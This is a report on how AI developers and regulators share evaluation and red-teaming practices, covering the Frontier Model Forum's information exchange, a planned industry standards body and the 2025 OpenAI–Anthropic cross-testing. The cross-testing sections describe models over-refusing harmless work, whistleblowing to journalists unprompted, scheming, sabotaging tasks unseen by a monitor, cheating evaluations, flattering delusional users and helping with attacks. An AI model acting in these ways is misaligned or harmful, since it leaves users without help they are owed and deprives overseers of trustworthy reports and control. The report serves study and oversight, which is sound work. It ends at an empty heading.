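# Sharing evaluation and red-teaming practices among AI developers and regulators

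## What is shared, with whom, and what counts as adoption

Companies that build AI test their models to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and whether the protections against misuse work. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do similar testing. Third-party evaluators, which belong to neither industry nor government, also test models or review developers' tests. Over the past few years, these organisations have begun to share test methods, software, the flaws they discover and results with one another. Much of this activity involves frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

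The case for sharing rests largely on how unevenly knowledge about models is spread. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but much of this never reaches anyone outside. Testers also work in different ways. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is a part, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", and NIST sought comments on a draft guide to automated testing until March 2026. It is unclear whether pooling, the seemingly obvious remedy, works, since Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence that any current practice for managing AI risk is effective in the real world.

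### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, scored by a stated method. One example, from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is testing how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, the UK and the US. To run this test, the tester first writes down what "graduate-level science" covers, then chooses a set of multiple-choice questions that fits, puts every question to the model in the same format and reports the share of correct answers. A fixed set of questions of this kind is called a benchmark, and testers can use it to compare the scores of different models.

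In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures meant to stop the system from causing harm. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, gives the example of a social media platform that plans to install a chatbot children will probably use, and worries that it might produce pornography. The testers look at past incidents with similar chatbots, ask civil society groups how children come across such material, and use what they learn to write prompts. They change the prompts as they see what works. If deliberate misspellings get past the content filter, the platform can extend its list of prohibited prompts.

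The science test measures an ability and the chatbot exercise measures a protection, and a good result on one is little evidence about the other. A model that refuses every question about dangerous pathogens will score zero on a test of pathogen knowledge, but anyone who gets past the refusals may still be able to obtain that knowledge. People testing abilities therefore use capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings over several runs until refusals and misunderstandings no longer hide what the model can do. People testing safeguards leave the protections on and attack them. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that a red team testing guardrails should also get an unguarded version of the model, because the difference between the two versions shows how much the guardrails contribute.

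CSET notes that a red-team exercise can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that most exercises stop as soon as harmful text appears, and that reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. The harmful text is therefore much weaker evidence that anyone became more dangerous than it is that a safeguard failed.

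### The dispute over the word "red-teaming"

The term "red-teaming" comes from the US military, which by the 1960s used it for teams that modelled Soviet behaviour. It reached AI from computer security, where its meaning is fairly settled, but it has never had a settled meaning in AI. A US executive order of 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, objected that this left open which flaws count, who should look for them and with what resources, and what should happen to the findings.

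Feffer and colleagues then examined six publicly reported exercises, covering Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Some teams were made up of chosen experts, others of crowdworkers who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and others of language models. According to two of the reports, red-teaming ran for six or seven months before release. Every exercise turned up harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. They concluded that red-teaming is useful as a loose family of methods, but that presenting it as the answer to every regulatory concern verges on "security theater".

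The count of six out of six needs care because the sample came from published reports and news stories, which are unlikely to include a model that a company quietly dropped after a bad exercise. The finding about definitions has held up better. At a CSET workshop in December 2024, participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some red-teamers and researchers dispute even that. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) instead emphasises coverage of a system's whole "harm surface". In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still finds no consensus on scope and repeats the worry that some of the work is for show. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical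 Practice* (2026) adds that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, are named in regulation or have caused public controversy.

Differences in what "red-teaming" means matter to anyone trying to pool practices. Two companies can both truthfully report that they red-teamed a model even if one hired crowdworkers for an afternoon and the other gave specialists six months.

### What can be shared

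Written test methods are the easiest thing to share. A method describes how to choose, set up and score a test, and it mostly helps newcomers, including regulators who need to judge other people's tests. Some methods include no test questions. For example, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, describes a draft framework with four stages by which an organisation can build its own evaluation. An organisation that shares its method risks little beyond exposing gaps in its procedure and perhaps being held to that procedure later.

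Test items are the actual questions and prompts. Ofcom lists two early public collections: the Allen Institute for AI's set of 100,000 prompts for eliciting toxic text, and a trial benchmark from ML Commons, an industry and research group, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Publishing test items helps anyone who wants to compare models, but developers can train on them, so the publisher may no longer be able to rely on the test.

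Organisations that receive shared test software do not have to write their own code to send prompts, record answers and score them. UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot both include many public benchmarks. Small evaluators probably gain most. The organisation that shares the software has to maintain it and takes on some responsibility, since an error in shared code will affect the results of everyone who uses it.

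Sharing flaws is harder. A typical flaw is a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Other developers have good reason to want these prompts because, as Bengio and colleagues note, separately developed models may process information in similar ways and so share weaknesses. Attackers want them for the same reason. A developer that shares its flaws also risks bad publicity and perhaps legal claims. Practice in the six early exercises varied accordingly. One developer released all 38,961 attacks from its exercise, two released examples, and the other three published no specific examples.

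Results, meaning scores and findings for a particular model, help customers, regulators and rival developers judge how it compares with others. A developer that shares them may look worse than a competitor that tested less thoroughly. Results can also mislead the people who receive them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge (a person or a program) counts as successful. They argue that we can conclude a jailbreak scoring 0.65 is stronger than one scoring 0.40 only if both rates estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity validly.

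A difference in the number of attempts alone can make two results incomparable. If an attack works with probability *p* on a single try, a tester who makes *n* independent tries and counts the attack as successful if any of them works should expect a success rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 50, that rate is about 0.92, so one laboratory could report 5% and another 92% for the same attack on the same model without either making a mistake. Shared results are therefore much more useful when they include the method.

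Finally, a company can share how it decides whether to delay a release, including which results would cause a delay, who has the authority to order one, and what happened last time. This is most useful to regulators and to other developers who face the same choice. Companies have made some progress here. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025, a document that describes how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. A record of actual decisions reveals more than a plan, but it is also riskier to share because it shows outsiders when the company overrode its own plan.

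### Platforms, registries and exchanges

A shared platform is software or infrastructure that several organisations use to run tests. A registry is a maintained list of tests, results, practices or auditors, with rules for entry. An exchange is an arrangement for members to share methods or findings with one another under agreed terms.

| Form | Who contributes | Who checks the entries | Who may see them |
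|---|---|---|---|
| Shared platform | The host, and often users who add tests | The host or the software's maintainers | Anyone, if the code and tests are open; only the host, if the test data are sealed |
| Registry | Organisations that submit an entry | A registrar, against the entry rules | The public or a restricted group |
| Exchange | Members | Often only the members who receive the material | Members, and others only if the terms allow it |

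Real schemes mix these features. For example, a catalogue of tests attached to software is both a registry and part of a platform. The third column probably matters most in practice, because a list that nobody checks can grow quickly while readers learn very little from it.

### Why organisations hold back

Good tests cost money to develop, so a developer may do best by using the tests others share and contributing few of its own. If many developers free-ride in this way, few tests will be shared. The nearest evidence concerns safety spending in general. Bengio and colleagues describe how a firm that delays a release for extra testing can lose market share to less cautious rivals. But developers also have reasons to share. A developer whose test becomes the common standard gains influence over how everyone else measures safety, and every developer suffers if a rival's failure damages the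 industry's reputation.

Trade secrets are the second obstacle. A detailed test report can reveal how a company built a model or what it plans to sell. CSET accepts that companies have understandable commercial and security reasons to withhold such details, but finds that their silence delays the development of common practice. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is keeping a secret to protect a product or to hide a poor test. Competition law may also limit what rival companies can tell each other.

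An information hazard is true information that does harm when it spreads. In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) explains that publishing red-teaming results lets outsiders hold a company to account, but a description of a working attack can show the next attacker what to do. She proposes that developers send results to a central body, with a log of the steps taken to fix each problem, and that standard-setters consider tiered reporting. This limits the hazard, but it also leaves fewer people who can notice that a fix does not work.

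Finally, tests become less useful over time because models may be trained on their questions. A model trained this way can score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure, a problem known as contamination. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk. NIST (2026) has built a shared platform, the AI Technology Evaluation programme, around held-out tests, which are kept from those who will face them. Developers volunteer models for testing on data they have not seen, with common metrics and scoring. Even when questions are secret, training on a test's format can raise scores, and outsiders cannot check the questions for errors.

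These obstacles are smallest for written methods and open software, and largest for information about unfixed flaws and records of decisions. One would therefore expect developers and regulators to share methods and software widely and keep the rest private. Unfortunately, the material that is easiest to share is also the easiest to accept without changing any practices.

### Nominal adoption and the five levels of evidence

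Nominal adoption means joining a scheme, signing a commitment or filing a report without a matching change in practice. It can happen in good faith, as when a company signs up intending to use a test and then loses the engineer who was going to run it.

Membership figures can't show whether adoption is real or nominal, so it helps to grade the evidence. For example, a hypothetical company called Larkfield is about to release a language model and downloads a shared suite of tests for whether a model can help with cyberattacks.

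1. Joined. Larkfield downloads the suite and announces that it has adopted it. A download record or a press release is enough to show this.
2. Used the shared material. Larkfield runs the tests on a model. Logs or published scores would show it, though the model might be last year's.
3. Used it as intended. Larkfield runs the full suite on the version it plans to release, early enough to act on the results, and makes the effort at elicitation that the instructions call for. To confirm this, someone has to compare the logs with the instructions.
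4. Changed a decision or a safeguard. The scores are worse than expected, and Larkfield postpones the release or adds a filter. The evidence would be a dated record that ties the change to the result, along with some reason to think that Larkfield would not have made the change anyway.
5. Reduced failures or harm. After the change, fewer people succeed in using the model for attacks. This takes measurements from actual use and a comparison, for example with similar companies that never ran the suite.

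Evidence that a company has reached one level does not show that it has reached the next. Larkfield might run every test correctly and release the model regardless of the results, or add a filter that attackers get around within a week. A company can also stop at the third level for a good reason, because properly run tests may find nothing that needs changing. It would be unfair to call that nominal adoption, but clean results cannot show whether the company would have acted on a bad one.

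Published measures tend to cover only the lower levels of this scale. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades evaluation resources, reserves its top tier for benchmarks and datasets that are maintained and used abroad, with cooperation or platform support. Use abroad is evidence of the second level. In some of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, developers went further and proposed or made changes to their models in response to the testers' findings. But there was no standard for reporting whether the changes had worked, and it was often impossible to tell from the public record whether a developer had dealt adequately with the risks. These exercises therefore reach the fourth level at best.

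## Information exchange through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers have good reasons to keep unfixed flaws to themselves, and the Frontier Model Forum tries to let competitors share them privately. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded this industry non-profit in July 2023 to build secure ways for companies, governments and others to exchange information about AI safety. In May 2024 the Forum announced that Amazon and Meta had joined. It had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, also said that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations and has a policy against lobbying.

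According to a copy of the Forum's membership page on Longterm Wiki, a company that wants to join must publicly acknowledge AI's safety risks, disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, support safety research and commit to the Forum for at least three years. It must also have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, but it could meet that condition without delaying any releases.

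### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to decide what information these competitors could share. All six members signed the resulting voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information that members may exchange.

Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model go wrong) and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission. Members may share information about possible attackers, the routes they take and technical indicators of an attack. Capabilities of concern are those that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping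 to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

These kinds of information are useful to different people. A safeguards team can try a shared jailbreak on its own model the same day, and a security team can search its logs for a known attacker. Nobody can fix anything in response to news that a rival's model has begun to help with pathogen work, but other developers may use it to decide which tests to run next.

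The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief published in May, lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. A company that receives a jailbreak may use it in red-teaming, improve its defences against it, or generate training examples that teach its model to resist it. The company may not use the information to make its product more attractive to customers.

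In the brief, the Forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum argues that companies would share less if telling other members about a flaw triggered a duty to tell a regulator. This is plausible, though the Forum's own members would have to do the reporting. For now, the exchange covers only the six companies, and the Forum says it is still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. A regulator therefore learns about these flaws only if a member tells it separately, for example through one of the voluntary channels that some developers have with CAISI.

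### From finder to recipient

The most nearly traceable item in the Forum's documents is a set of jailbreaks that Anthropic published. In its 2025 announcement, the Forum said it had arranged for researchers to tell their counterparts at the other firms about these jailbreaks and about OpenAI's threat reports. It called these "preliminary briefings", which suggests that the researchers at the other firms heard before the public did, but it did not say so outright.

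The Forum did not say when it sent the notification, which jailbreaks it concerned, or which companies received it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the recipients tried the jailbreaks on their own models, whether any worked, or how long any fixes took. This was also an easy case for sharing, because Anthropic published its findings anyway, so the Forum gave other companies a head start at most. A harder test would be a flaw that the company that found it wanted to keep from the public and could have kept from its competitors too.

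Even less information is public about later sharing. The Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* lists three documents: the announcement, a February 2026 progress update and the issue brief. Felstead (2025) remarked in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of the mechanism were public. The later documents describe the permitted uses, but the Forum has not published how many items members have shared, how long they take to respond or how often they have declined to share something.

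The volume of information each member shares would show whether one or two companies supply nearly everything while the rest free-ride. Response times matter because a warning about a jailbreak is of little use if it arrives after attackers have started using it. Refusals to share are probably the hardest to count, since a company can simply never mention a flaw, but they are also where commercial caution is likely to show up under a voluntary agreement. The Forum could publish totals for most of these measures without describing any attack.

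### The Forum's account of its first year

The Forum first reported results in February 2026, in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used the exchange to work on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads between animals might come from a vet or from someone planning an attack, and a model that always refuses will not help the vet. The Forum has developed documents on good practice for model outputs in such cases, in both biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for evaluating those outputs. It promised to say more about these later in the year, and it plans to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to release publicly.

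The update included a plan to try out sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May, the Forum said it was still working towards this.

In February, the Forum wrote that the information had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. In May, it made a stronger claim, that the information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This implies that the exchange has reached the fourth level of evidence, a changed decision or safeguard. But the Forum did not name an improvement, the company that made it or the shared item that prompted it.

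The signatures are good evidence of the first level, joining. For the second, that members have used the shared material, the Forum's statement is some evidence because six companies with reputations at stake could contradict it. There is no independent evidence for any higher level. A single dated account of a safeguard that one member added after another's warning would change this, and the company could publish it once the flaw was no longer dangerous.

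The Frontier Model Forum has developed a framework for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. In a statement of support, Amazon said the industry previously had no agreed method for doing this. A common scale could help a company that receives several jailbreaks decide which to deal with first. So far, the public evidence for the framework consists mostly of endorsements from companies that helped write it. Outsiders could check it more easily if members published ratings for real jailbreaks.

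### Competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Felstead identifies four ways cooperation on AI safety might cause problems under this law: companies might restrict output, fix prices, divide up markets or share commercially sensitive information. The Forum's exchange comes closest to the last. If a company warns its rivals that an unreleased model can find software vulnerabilities on its own, it also tells them how far development has got and perhaps when to expect a release.

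The Forum's design is partly a response to this problem. The narrow categories keep most commercial information out, and the list of permitted uses makes it harder for a company to treat a safety warning as market research. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements also protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. These precautions look sensible, but outsiders cannot see how the Forum enforces them or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

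Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter cooperation even if the fear has little legal basis. Until 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies jointly held that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination existing law permits. Felstead's proposals include such guidance and new legislation modelled on existing protections for information sharing and joint research. In June 2026, more than a year after the Forum's members signed their agreement, Meserole was still asking the government to explain what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He said guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable.

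Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers have many legitimate uses for it, but Meserole is concerned with outsiders who do it on an industrial scale and in breach of the stronger model's terms of service. The copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, and if somebody releases it openly, attackers can use it freely. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published documents on the problem in February 2026. A developer that detects such a campaign could tell the others what to look for, and this would seem to fit the Forum's category of threats. However, distillation also produces cheaper competitors, so developers who cooperate against it protect their own sales as well as the public. This makes their legal position less secure than when they cooperate against jailbreaks.

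OpenAI seems less worried about antitrust law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports on a 15 September briefing by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief. Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He compared this work to that of the airline industry, where companies have long helped each other with safety.

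The comparison works well for pooling knowledge of hazards. It works less well for what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed three days earlier in an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems. Companies that agreed to slow down together would be agreeing to produce less, or to produce it later, which looks much more like the restriction of output on Felstead's list. Whether developers need an exemption therefore depends largely on what they intend to coordinate. Even a company that believes its conduct is lawful may want a regulator to confirm it before its lawyers will let engineers talk freely.

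Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption. Their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Claims Journal. That would cover much of what the Forum does and perhaps distillation, but apparently not a joint slowdown. By mid-September the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to a person familiar with the matter, but any AI proposal looked unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

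### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels because this would be faster than setting up new institutions. By September, three Forum members were planning a new institution, an idea that came from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) describes his July proposal for a US-led organisation that would create benchmarks for dangerous abilities, for example in cybersecurity. Hassabis hoped to launch it by the end of the year.

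His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and licenses people who work in the industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

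In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on an AI standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

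The companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 gives a fuller account of The Information's reporting in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, and attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

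According to the same account, the Authority would have four main jobs. It would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify what the companies must do to honour their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. All four go beyond the Forum's exchange, which leaves each member to decide what to share and what to do about it. Specifying the voluntary commitments could be especially useful, because a company can easily claim to have kept a vague one.

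In September, the working group had not settled whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but several members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up, and nobody had worked out how the two bodies would divide the work. The membership rules and the choice of leaders were also undecided. The names under discussion for leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden.

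The biggest gap is enforcement. Stan notes that the companies have not set out what powers the Authority would have. FINRA can discipline the firms it oversees and itself answers to a public agency. Without disciplinary powers or public oversight, the Authority would depend on its members' willingness to obey it, much as the Forum depends on its members' willingness to share. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had argued in July that the effectiveness of a FINRA-style body would depend on design choices that were still open.

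Critics have also objected to who would write the rules. The Authority would define which models count as "frontier" and therefore need evaluation, and 李 reports worries that this would let the largest companies create a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, but if their models became capable enough, they might later have to meet standards written by their competitors. However, a high threshold would spare small developers the cost of testing, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic know more than most about how to test such models. It is too early to judge the objection without membership rules, but one obvious way to answer it would be to give outsiders a vote on the threshold.

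Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination altogether and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum criticised companies and policymakers for sometimes responding to public concern by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

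In early December 2026, the Authority was still best described as a plan, and the companies' target for launching it had not yet passed. An aggregator's October claim that it had launched remains unconfirmed. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended a reception at Buckingham Palace for the launch of a different initiative, the Dumfries House Principles for AI. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, and that they are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. Hassabis backed the principles and was still calling for international standards.

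## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is private, so outsiders learn little about what its members discover. In the summer of 2025, however, two members, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, explain that Anthropic aimed to find the most worrying things a model might try to do if it had the chance, not to estimate how often such chances arise in real use. OpenAI limited its evaluation in much the same way.

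### How the exercise worked

Each company tested the other's models through the public API, which lets outside software send prompts to a model. Each also relaxed some safety filters outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. A request that succeeded in the exercise might therefore fail in a product such as ChatGPT, which can add its own instructions and filters.

| | Anthropic as tester | OpenAI as tester |
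|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |
| Main method | Long conversations improvised by an AI agent | Fixed sets of prompts, plus simulated tasks |

Both companies ran the same tests on their own models for comparison. Two of the OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models have a setting that turns this on or off.

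In Anthropic's main test, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user. It started from one of 250 short instructions and improvised the rest of the scenario. Claude Opus 4 also scored the transcripts, nearly always blind to which model was being tested. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. These scores depend heavily on which instructions the researchers wrote, so Bowman and colleagues treat the absolute values as meaningless and consider only clear differences between models.

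OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, such as by translating it or adding a list of distracting rules. To test for scheming, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, on 13 simulated tasks and ran each one 100 times. One gives the model an impossible programming job to see whether it will claim to have finished.

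### Misuse and sycophancy

Anthropic's most serious finding was that, when the standing instructions encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks, make drugs and bombs, and develop spyware. A direct request was usually enough, though the tester sometimes needed several attempts or a flimsy excuse. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it often cooperated less fully and needed a more elaborate pretext. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious.

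Caution also led o3 to refuse harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In one conversation, o3 was supposed to be a security assistant but refused to review a requirements document.

The advantage of o3 over the Claude models also depended on the method. Anthropic ran a second automated tester 50 times on each model, using many short attempts instead of long conversations, and o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models. Bowman and colleagues describe o4-mini somewhat inconsistently. In their summary, they group it with o3 as at least as well behaved as Claude overall, but in their detailed findings they group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on several measures, including misuse.

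OpenAI's nearest equivalent was its jailbreak test, on which the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. But both Claude models had one real weakness, in that they sometimes answered a forbidden question if the user put it in the past tense, for example by asking which tactics for promoting racism used to work.

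Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user or praise for them. Only Anthropic reported tests of it, and every model except o3 struggled to some degree. In the worst cases, which were especially common with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, a model encouraged a simulated user who seemed to be delusional. The model typically suggested at first that the user seek help, then began agreeing with them after a few turns. However, o3 also gave a simulated cancer patient detailed advice on gathering evidence that an oncologist was poisoning them, and never questioned the increasingly implausible story.

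### Declining to answer or answering wrongly

The two companies' models differed most clearly in OpenAI's tests of hallucination, the tendency to state invented facts. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also invented more facts. GPT-4o, which had done badly on misuse, did best on this test.

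On a second set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. When the ratios are equal, which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Suppose two models each give one wrong answer for every right one. Asked 100 questions, a model that declines 70 gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a model that declines 10 gets 45 right and 45 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and a refusal scores nothing, their totals are 15(1 − *c*) and 45(1 − *c*). The model that answers more questions scores higher if *c* is below 1 and lower if *c* is above 1. Someone looking for ideas to check later might prefer the model that answers more, while someone writing a medical leaflet might prefer the one that declines more.

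OpenAI thinks the refusals show that the Claude models are aware of their own uncertainty. The refusals may instead reflect general caution, because the Claude models were only as accurate as o3 on the questions they answered. If they knew as much as o3 and mostly declined questions they would have got wrong, they should have been more accurate on the rest. Perhaps they knew less, or perhaps they declined many questions they could have answered. Refusal rates also varied widely by topic. Sonnet 4 declined 33% of history questions and 81% of music questions, and only a quarter of its music answers were right. These results apply to models working from memory, since OpenAI found the questions almost trivial for models that could search the web.

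### What a rival can find

Developers tend to test for failures they already know about and train their models until they pass. A rival's tests are closer to held-out tests. Bowman and colleagues add that no single team can try every way of designing a scenario.

Anthropic had already noticed that Claude Opus 4 would occasionally engage in whistleblowing, reporting apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. When it tested OpenAI's models for the same behaviour, they all occasionally did it too. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists when executives tried to restore preferential treatment for luxury hotels. OpenAI lists whistleblowing among the specialised subjects where Anthropic's tests went beyond OpenAI's own priorities. But most of Anthropic's findings matched problems OpenAI was already working on, so the tests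 seem mainly to have confirmed what OpenAI knew.

Testing a rival's model can also reveal faults in the test itself. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI asked how a landlord could disguise his prejudice against certain tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants and advice on complying with fair housing law, but the automatic grader counted this as a successful attack. The grader typically made such mistakes when a model redirected the request instead of refusing bluntly. It made them with every model, but more often with the Claude models. A company that tested only its own models might have taken longer to notice the problem.

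### Why the scores do not rank the models

Many of the tests were designed to break a particular model. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed conversations that human red-teamers had developed against specific models. The Claude models did very well on it, perhaps partly because nobody had searched for their weak points. Anthropic had likewise built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. This should favour the other company's models. Yet OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models on scheming, even though it had developed nearly all of those tasks against its own smaller reasoning models. Taken at face value, that result is slightly unflattering to Claude, but 13 artificial tasks are too few to be conclusive.

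Anthropic's software was built for Claude and described tools, such as a command line, in plain text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism for tool use. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, almost certainly for this reason. In a separate sabotage test, the Claude models were significantly better at completing a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of this difference to their software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next.

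OpenAI's comparisons had similar problems. In one test, OpenAI asked models to act as a maths tutor and resist students' attempts to extract the answer, but left out the "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude does not have. With that layer restored, o3 scored above 0.98. OpenAI also usually tested Claude with its reasoning on, whereas Anthropic's main test left it off.

The exercise covered only models that were already public, so its findings came too late to influence their release. Anthropic also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its tools did not work with that model.

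An outside tester can avoid some of these difficulties by giving every company's models the same scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, recently compared how often models cheat to get a high score without doing the task. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, including 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about either company's models.

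### Changes after the exercise

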